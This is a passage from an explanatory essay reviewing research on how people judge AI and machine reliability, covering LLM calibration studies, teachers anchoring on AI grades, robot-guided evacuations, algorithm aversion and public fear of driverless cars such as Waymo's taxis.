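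Some of the expectations were reasonable but wrong. One model, Llama-2 70B, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly immoral. In each case, people who had seen the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

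The researchers compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B), StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model, using a weight, α, for the harm done by a wrong answer:

score when the model is right = believed chance that it is right

score when the model is wrong = α × (1 − believed chance that it is right)

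Each score is the total divided by the highest possible score. With α at 1, for a user who needs only 50% confidence to use the model, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. With α at 99, for a user who needs 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379.

At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. A score of 0.379 means that people would have been roughly 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, which is poor calibration for anyone who needs near certainty. But the best of the eight models at this setting, Alpaca, scored only 0.392, or about 61% confidence, so the reversal is very small. It also depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that Vafa and colleagues estimated with a statistical model trained on the survey. The evidence that people misjudge all eight models is stronger than the evidence that they misjudge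 GPT-4 the most.

Vafa and colleagues explain that a better model can do worse in practice because its successes lead users to trust it with tasks it cannot do. Imagine a system that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users soon notice that the first system is bad at calculus and stop asking it calculus questions. They see the second solve an advanced problem and trust it with all three subjects, including basic calculus.

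### When people do not mind strange errors

One recent experiment suggests that people do not always punish errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew simple diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

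More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference, as bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller difference could still exist. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after easy errors than after hard ones.

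Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways if they can see the pattern. A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, since it can do long division but cannot read a sentence, yet it is easy to predict. Their experiment showed the diagrams in order of complexity, either ascending or descending, which made the pattern easy to notice. The parents who read Dewey's strange answers had no such pattern to learn from.

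This fits the idea that projection comes from a lack of information, and suggests that the blind spot is a habit people can drop when the machine's failures are regular enough. People may still learn more slowly about AI than about other people. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of past predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human.

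### What people think machine errors are like

The evidence so far concerns where people expect machines to fail. People also have beliefs about what those failures are like, and these beliefs do not always favour machines.

One such theory is that AI systems are all much the same. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people about government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised an AI's failure more widely than a person's. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found the same pattern in four experiments and linked it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

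The theory that AI systems fail in the same ways is partly right. Copies of one model do share failures, but the theory is less accurate for models from different makers. People who hold it expect correlated failure and may even overestimate it.

Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, report that people expect AI to make fewer errors than humans but to be more likely to make a severe one. They suggest that people expect most human errors to be small, but learn from using computers that a computer's answer can be wildly wrong as easily as slightly wrong.

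Someone can believe that a robot makes fewer errors than a surgeon and still feel safer with the surgeon, if they think the robot's errors are more often severe. Suppose they believe that in 1,000 operations the surgeon makes nine minor errors and one severe one, while the robot makes two of each. If a severe error is ten times as bad as a minor one, the surgeon's errors add up to 9 + 10 = 19 units of harm and the robot's to 2 + 20 = 22, even though the robot makes fewer than half as many errors.

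In two of the studies by Escoe and colleagues, participants saw two graphs and decided which described a human and which a machine, first for surgeons and then for drivers. One graph showed many errors, most of them minor. The other showed fewer errors, with severe ones about as common as minor ones. Most people matched the second graph to the machine. But the graphs differed in two ways, so someone who believed only that machines make fewer errors would also have made that choice.

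The other studies measured preferences. Participants were more reluctant to let a machine deliver an expensive package than a cheap one. In a medical scenario, they preferred a human for an emergency appendix operation, where severe errors were possible, but had no preference between a human and a machine for an X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. Fear of severe machine errors could explain these results, but so could a desire for a human to take responsibility when the stakes are high. Surgery also differs from an X-ray in ways other than the severity of possible errors.

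If people do believe that machines fail rarely but disastrously, that counts against the claim that they simply overlook machine failures. But the belief is not always accurate. Waymo's figures show a larger reduction in serious-injury crashes than in injury crashes overall, the opposite of what someone with this belief would expect. The belief also does little to help people identify a system's weaknesses. A passenger who worries that a driverless taxi might suddenly swerve into a wall may still see no reason to worry about a closed freeway lane.

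## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

If AI systems feel safer than they are, people checking a machine's work should miss errors they would catch in a person's. The cleanest way to test this is to show everyone the same mistake and change only whether a person or a machine appears to have made it. One large experiment did this with teachers. In other experiments, people took advice from robots in simulated drone strikes, fires and shootings, and many followed a robot that was wrong.

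Following a machine's bad advice is overreliance, but it doesn't show why people followed it. They may believe that a machine has no human failings like anger and fatigue. They may also treat it as an authority, stay close to the first number they see (psychologists call this *anchoring*), have too little time to think, or want to avoid the effort of checking. These other causes could make people follow a human adviser just as readily, so a study without a human adviser can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine.

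### Greek teachers and a wrong score

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a score that was always wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the score was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the score was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to attribute the score to a colleague or to an algorithm. Each teacher then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

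gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct answers would have a gap of 0. The average gaps were:

| Score of 5/10 | Fair mark | Gap, colleague's score | Gap, AI score | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

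In the study's main result, a harsh score left a 22% larger gap when teachers thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. That percentage is the difference, adjusted for each teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, divided by the gap for a colleague's score (0.300 ÷ 1.384). The raw averages differ by only 14%. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, such adjustments would normally change the estimate only a little, but here they raised it by half. The evidence that the label mattered is good, but its effect could well be smaller than 22%.

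The wrong score seems to have mattered more than the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, even though they could have marked the exercise by counting to four. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested score. Nobody marked the exercise without one, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown. Anchoring alone can't explain the extra 0.2 to 0.3 points for the AI label unless teachers anchor more strongly on a machine's score than on a person's.

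The label made no significant difference for lenient scores. The interval is wide enough to include an effect of 0.30, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treated harsh and lenient AI scores differently. An analysis of both groups together provides better evidence, since the label had a significantly larger effect on harsh scores than on lenient ones.

### Why teachers left harsh AI scores in place

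The teachers who let the AI's harsh score stand rated the algorithm well below the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is misleading, because these teachers trusted the AI less than the colleague but still corrected it less when it was harsh.

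Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the teacher's opinion of the grader's ability:

effect through ability = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (effect of perceived ability on the gap)

The result was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The same calculation for how responsible the grader seemed gave 0.143, or 48%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

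A bigger difficulty is that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, even when the score was harsh, which should make the first term negative. The product can then be positive only if the second term is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought less of a grader left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that mark.

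The explanation may instead be that a harsh score damaged the colleague's credibility but not the algorithm's. Teachers thought less of a colleague who marked too harshly than of one who marked too generously, but their opinion of the algorithm was the same in both cases.

Beliefs about anger and fatigue could explain why the label affected only harsh scores. Pei and colleagues found that graders give lower marks late in a pile. A teacher who sees a colleague's 5 on work worth an 8 may suspect tiredness or a bad mood, but wouldn't suspect a program of either. People rarely blame fatigue for a generous score, so the label would make little difference there. One teacher in the study made a similar connection, writing that AI "lacks emotional flexibility; it is fair and accurate in science subjects".

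The study offers little support for this explanation beyond the pattern itself. Teachers were not asked about the grader's mood or fatigue. If they had suspected the harsh colleague of spite, their ratings of the grader's intent or fairness should have explained part of the effect, but neither did so to a significant degree. Some teachers distrusted the machine because it lacked feeling. Of the written comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, three in four were about moral or ethical blind spots, such as an inability to allow for a student's illness or family circumstances.

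Effort and time pressure are unlikely to explain the difference between the labels, because the marking was equally easy in both groups. Authority is a more plausible explanation, given the result for responsibility. A teacher who thinks the system is responsible for its own scores has less reason to step in.

The effect of the label on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those with only a first degree. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between these groups are uncertain, but the results provide no evidence that people who are comfortable with technology check it more carefully.

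### Random advice on drone strikes

Unlike the teachers, who had the right answer in front of them, the people tested by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* could not be sure of the answer. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as an enemy or civilian target. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

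The robot disagreed at random half the time, whether or not the participant was right. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people in a laboratory) and 67.3% in the second (423 people online). They made similar changes to their decisions about whether to kill. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer.

In the first experiment, participants were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot. Their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), an announcement from the researchers' university, says the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%, but that figure applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials, accuracy would have been about 63%.

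Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. They were more likely to change an answer when they had been less confident in it. The published figures also imply that they abandoned about 72% of their incorrect answers and 53% of their correct ones, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree.

Changing an answer is sensible if the adviser is more reliable. Suppose a participant is right with probability p and the robot with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the participant is right is

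p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a participant who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a robot that is right 80% of the time, the participant has a 39% chance of being right and should switch. The mistake was therefore believing that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

They had little chance of finding out otherwise, because nobody told them whether their answers were right and there were only 12 trials. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with this participant about four times, while the random robot disagreed about six times. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but one or two extra disagreements would be weak evidence. The better warning came at the start, when the robot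 said it could make mistakes and the decision was the participant's.

Time pressure doesn't explain the result, because participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked. Holbrook and colleagues also doubt that obedience to authority explains all of it, since people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. But participants gave those ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot as more intelligent because they had just deferred to it several times.

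The second experiment also bears on whether a calm machine is more persuasive. It compared three robots on a screen: a humanoid with facial expressions and gestures, a box-like machine that spoke in the same way, and the same machine using only text. A questionnaire on "safety" mainly measured how calm each robot seemed. The text-only machine scored 4.47 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the humanoid. Yet participants gave way to the text-only machine slightly less often (in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid and 68.9% for the talking box). These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if apparent calm made people defer.

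No participant received advice from a human, and a person who confidently reported seeing an enemy symbol might have been just as persuasive. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, compared robot and human advisers. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. People may trust a machine to remember symbols but still reject its view of whether an attack is right. If so, its lack of human feeling would be a disadvantage when it gives moral advice.

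### Following a robot in an emergency

In a Georgia Tech experiment described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a room, guiding half of them badly on the way. Artificial smoke then set off a fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot's directions out, including those who had just seen it fail.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, including those in further tests. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. In some runs it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In others it stopped moving, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. During the alarm it pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead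 of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot, because smoke filled the hallway they had used to enter and a building's emergency robot might well lead them to another way out. Their behaviour was more worrying in further tests, where the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Participants began to question it, but some still followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

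The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. This explanation fits better than that of team member Alan Wagner, who said that people seem to believe such robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault". The volunteers whom the robot had just led into the wrong room can't have fully believed that. The researchers also point out that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If people trusted the robot because they believed machines lack human failings, they should have trusted it in those simulations too.

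홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes the latest experiment of this kind, which researchers at the University of California, Merced published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. About 300 students wore virtual reality headsets that first showed a copy of the real laboratory. A robot then guided them through a simulated building, took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. Next, a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around the neck and felt warmth from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

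When the robot told participants to follow it, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place toward the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that looked less human. When the robot instead switched itself off, every participant escaped or hid. People therefore understood the danger and knew what to do about it, but the robot's instruction changed their behaviour.

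Participants might have followed the robot because they thought the simulation required it. The researchers tried to prevent this, according to *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, the 2023 plan for the shooting scenario by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues. The robot told participants they could go anywhere and use any exit they saw, and had them practise by leaving the first building through an exit of their choice. People might also behave differently when the fire isn't real. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier evacuation study in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit, speed and trust in the robot closely matched those in a physical building.

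The 2023 plan defines overtrust as underestimating either the harm that following a robot could cause or the chance that its advice is wrong. This is close to feeling safer than one is. But the researchers measured overtrust by whether people followed the robot, which a frightened person may do even while doubting it.

Fewer participants followed the robot that looked more like a machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel safe with machines because machines lack human weaknesses. Participants who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger. The researchers think that stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others, and that people treated the robot as a well-meaning companion. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook also suggests that people may stop feeling responsible when the robot is "in charge". Having a human guide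 follow the same script would test these explanations, because both would also apply to a person.

Other findings on human-like machines are mixed. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, found in a study of 50 people that errors made participants more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. In an emergency, people may still obey a robot they suspect because they have no time to act on their doubts. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. Of the findings on robots, this one comes closest to showing that a lack of emotion makes a machine more persuasive. But a flat voice can also sound more expert or official, so the lack of emotion may not explain the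 result.

### Danish doctors and an equally accurate test

An experiment with doctors suggests the opposite. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of an infection and chose a treatment, then received a test result and could revise both. Some learned that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test.

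The doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI than when it came from a dipstick. If a dipstick result would have raised a doctor's estimate from 50% to 70%, the same result from the AI would have raised it to only about 62%. Roughly a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. Records showed that these doctors' clinics used less technology, but they treated patients and prescribed drugs much as other doctors did.

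The doctors relied on the AI too little, which is evidence against any general claim that people trust machines more than they should. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing emotions, because the dipstick they preferred doesn't get tired or angry either. Its familiarity, or its established authority as a standard test, would explain their preference. The Greek teachers compared an AI with a colleague, so both results could hold if professionals give an AI's verdict more weight than a colleague's in some cases but less than a trusted instrument's. Neither study compared all three.

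The doctors who used the AI distrusted it but still misread it, because they ignored that a positive and a negative result can carry different amounts of information. For example, a hypothetical test might detect 90% of infections but also give a positive result for 40% of healthy patients. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection before the test, a positive result should raise it to 69%, and a negative one should lower it to 14%. A doctor who gives both results equal weight will react too strongly to the positive one, too weakly to the negative one, or both.

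Doctors also tended to count the same evidence twice when they saw the AI's result alongside another that added no new information. With the invented test, a second positive result that only repeats the first should leave the estimate at 69%, but a doctor who treats it as independent will raise it to 84%. Huang and colleagues found that such errors led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics when they used the AI, even though on average they gave its results less weight than the dipstick's.

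## Evidence that people judge machines as more dangerous than they are

If most people distrust AI as the Danish doctors did, the argument's conclusion is probably wrong. Research on risk perception, reactions to machine errors and driverless cars offers a good deal of evidence that people often overestimate the danger of machines.

### Dread and unfamiliar risks

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated the risks of various activities and technologies. Their ratings often did not match the number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first among 30 hazards. Risk experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first, which was closer to the yearly death tolls.

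Slovic found that two groups of qualities explained much of the pattern. *Dread risk* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come, while a train crash that kills many people may cause less alarm because people understand trains.

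A driverless car seems likely to rate high on both of Slovic's scales, dread and unfamiliarity, since its passengers cannot steer it and few people have used one. Slovic's account therefore predicts that the strange failures Schneier and Sanders describe will make AI feel less safe, though not for every system. An automated essay grader is also new, but few people would dread it.

Experiments on strange errors give mixed support. Parents lost more confidence in the chatbot Dewey after strange mistakes than after understandable ones, but in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, it made little difference whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams. Neither experiment involved physical danger.

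Comparing machines that are all free of anger and fatigue gives better evidence. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains over that period but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. The absence of anger and fatigue cannot explain why comfort with these machines moved in opposite directions. Slovic's account could explain it, because trains follow fixed tracks and driverless ones have carried passengers for decades.

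### What one visible error does to trust

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had departed from each US state. Before choosing whose forecasts to rely on, they watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human, according to the summary in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025).

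Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol of the University of Wisconsin asked 160 students to forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms over 14 rounds, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. Halfway through, the adviser gave bad advice. Quartz reported that students had trusted both advisers equally at the start. After the error, their use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to under 45%, a relative drop of more than a third. Their use of the human's advice fell by about 5%.

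Prahl suggested that people are used to nearly flawless performance from simpler automated systems and expect the same in forecasting, where no adviser can always be right. But if the students had expected more from the computer, we might expect them to have trusted it more at the start. Perhaps they thought a computer's error was more likely to recur, because a faulty program will probably repeat its mistake, while a specialist who gives one bad answer may just have misread a chart. That belief would be a reason to react more strongly to a computer's error, but the study did not test this explanation.

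Part of the reaction may be a dislike of whatever is new. In one of Tariq and colleagues' experiments, 594 people read about a college that had tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications. Thirty came from students who had failed to graduate, and whoever was tested missed 16 of them. The researchers also varied whether people or algorithms had done this work for the past ten years and were the usual choice at other colleges. Participants rated how serious the error was and how much continued use of the method concerned them, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 6:

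| Who made the error | People are the usual choice | Algorithms are the usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Human officer | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Difference | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Making the algorithm the usual choice removed more than half of the difference. Most of the change came from harsher ratings of the human officer, not from kinder ratings of the algorithm. If this holds outside the experiment, some of the extra suspicion of AI should fade as AI becomes ordinary.

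People may also reject an algorithm without misjudging how accurate it is. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people cared more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the same difference between two poor forecasts. A square root gives a simple illustration:

felt error = √(actual error)

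If the felt size of an error is its square root, an algorithm that is always off by 4 has a felt error of 2. A person who is perfect half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but a smaller average felt error, (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5. Someone who judges forecasts this way would choose the person. In one experiment, participants chose their own predictions over the algorithm's while recognising that the algorithm was better on average. This choice makes forecasts less accurate, but it is not evidence that people overestimate the algorithm's errors.

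Chicago Booth also reports Dietvorst's suggestion that this preference could slow the adoption of driverless cars. That is a large extrapolation from results about forecasting. If people judged crashes the same way, they would pay relatively little attention to the difference between a bad crash and a much worse one, which conflicts with Slovic's findings about dread.

### How people assign blame

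Harsh judgement after an accident is a different thing from felt safety, but it may influence how safe people feel afterwards. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States descriptions of actions and their results. They attributed each action at random to either a human or a machine. They found that people judged machines mainly by the harm they did, but judged humans by a combination of harm and intention. In simplified form:

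judgement of a machine ≈ a × harm

judgement of a person ≈ b × harm × intention

Here a and b are constants. When harm is plainly accidental, the intention term is small, so people excuse the human. In the book's driving scenario, they forgave a human driver more readily than a self-driving car. When harm looks deliberate, they judge the human more harshly than the machine. People also judged humans more harshly in cases of unfairness, such as biased hiring, and machines more harshly in cases of physical harm. Intention explained much of the difference for unfairness but not for physical harm.

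This suggests that lacking human failings could count both for and against a machine. A driver who rams another car in a rage clearly means harm, and people cannot easily attribute that intention to a robot. But people may sympathize with a driver who makes a mistake after a night shift, and a robot does not have the excuse of being tired. The scenarios did not test either case directly, and people may react differently to a written description than they would at the scene of a crash.

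The tendency to judge machines harshly for physical harm has at least one important exception. When a person and a machine share control of a car, the person's mistake can draw attention away from the machine's, and blame can shift toward the person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a car with two drivers, one of them a backup, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars.

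### Public fear of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best test of whether people overestimate the danger of machines, because both the surveys and the crash records are unusually detailed. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults whether it is currently safer to ride in a driverless car or in one driven by an average person. Sixty-five per cent chose the car driven by a person, 7% chose the driverless car and 12% saw no difference. Thirty-four per cent expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic, while 21% expected a decrease.

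Waymo's taxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have been measured. The majority who judge them more dangerous than human drivers therefore feel less safe than the evidence warrants.

In the same survey, only 25% listed a reduced risk of human error as an advantage of driverless taxis and 17% listed fewer accidents, while 59% named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage and 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations. Londoners' main worry about driverless taxis was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, which 48% chose, according to a survey summary published by the London Datastore. These answers count against the claim that people credit machines for lacking human failings and overlook their other failings, though people who worry about "unexpected situations" may not know that these include closed freeway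 lanes.

Some people seem to feel safer without a human driver who might threaten them, but this doesn't seem to make them trust the car's driving. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, described in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 23% rated driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Only 9% of residents thought driverless cars were safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers add that people may be worried about how other drivers react to the cars rather than about the technology.

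General discomfort is a poorer measure of felt safety. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. But Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons fear job losses most. Someone uneasy about job losses can still think the cars are safe.

Experience with driverless cars has not reassured the American public. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports that the share of Gallup respondents who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025. One possible reason is that crash counts grow with the fleet. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile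 had fallen. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has 4 × 0.75 = 3 times as many crashes. A resident who hears only about the crashes will think the cars are becoming more dangerous.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three studies with 4,566 participants in total. People were reluctant to adopt driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high, possibly unrealistic, safety standards. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion and to the *better-than-average effect*, here most people's belief that they drive better than most others.

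Suppose average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and one driver believes she would have 50. A driverless car that would have 60 is 40% safer than average, but she would think it more dangerous than driving herself. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would switch, even though switching would prevent 40 of every 100 crashes.

YouGov's figures suggest that people's overconfidence in their own driving plays only a small part in their current fear of self-driving cars. The share who thought a human driver was safer than a self-driving car was 65% when the human was an average driver and 72% when it was the respondent. Most people already thought the average driver was safer, so their opinion of their own skill could add little.

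### The San Francisco blackout

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that people hold driverless cars to a standard they would never apply to human drivers, and that people die because of the resulting delay. His main example is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city.

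Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, several at the same junctions, while human drivers honked and went around. Videos spread online, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury.

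Slotkin compares the stopped cars with a used bandage on a hospital floor. Patients cannot observe the quality of their surgery, so they judge it by what they can see, and a bandage reminds them that something could go wrong. Similarly, people who cannot observe a crash rate may judge a driverless car by whether it looks confused. Slotkin had this reaction himself when his Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster, a month after he argued in the *New York Times* that the safety data were becoming overwhelming. The car did nothing dangerous, but he found it hard to shake the feeling that it was broken.

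Slotkin's comparison with medicine offers a plausible explanation but doesn't test it. Another of his comparisons is misleading. He points out that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, while the blackout caused no injuries. But Americans drive roughly nine billion miles a day, so the death rate is about 1.3 per 100 million miles. At that rate, even a million miles of human driving would cause only 0.013 deaths on average, so a day without a death in one company's cars is almost no evidence of whether they are safer. Waymo's longer record, which Slotkin also cites, is much better evidence.

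The blackout also revealed a real weakness, because Waymo's cars all depended on the same remote staff and needed them at the same time. One driver who hesitates at a dark junction causes little trouble, but if staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 600 within an hour. Blocked junctions can delay an ambulance, and a crash count would not include that harm. Residents who took the videos as a warning about emergencies had some reason to, even if they were wrong about everyday driving.

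### When distrust is reasonable

Waymo's record comes from a few cities with little snow, while surveys usually ask about driverless cars in general. In YouGov's poll, 59% said there were no driverless taxis in their city or town. Someone in Minnesota can doubt that a driverless car could handle an icy road without contradicting the evidence from Phoenix. Other companies' cars may also be less safe than Waymo's. Slotkin notes that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox don't have to publish the mileage needed for a fair comparison, because the federal rule requires companies to report crashes but not miles.

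A good record also cannot rule out a rare catastrophe. Imagine a fault that causes 2,000 serious crashes at once, but only once in every ten billion miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the chance of not having seen it yet would be about 97%:

chance of no event = e^(−271.3 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.97

The average harm from this fault would be 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.20 serious crashes per million miles. Adding Waymo's measured rate of about 0.01 gives 0.21, roughly the rate for human drivers. A catastrophe that nobody has seen could therefore cancel Waymo's whole safety advantage. But it would have to involve 2,000 cars, almost half of Waymo's fleet, and there is no evidence that such a fault exists. It is reasonable to demand safeguards against a large, shared failure, but fear of one is a weak reason to think that today's taxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

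People may also distrust the companies that supply the evidence. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. The Justice Department charged Cruise with providing a false record, and the settlement included a $500,000 fine and three years of federal oversight. This gives people reason to discount what a company says about its own cars, though the insurance institute also supports Waymo's claims. Distrust of the figures would justify uncertainty, but only 15% of YouGov's respondents said they were unsure which was safer.

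### Before and after a visible error

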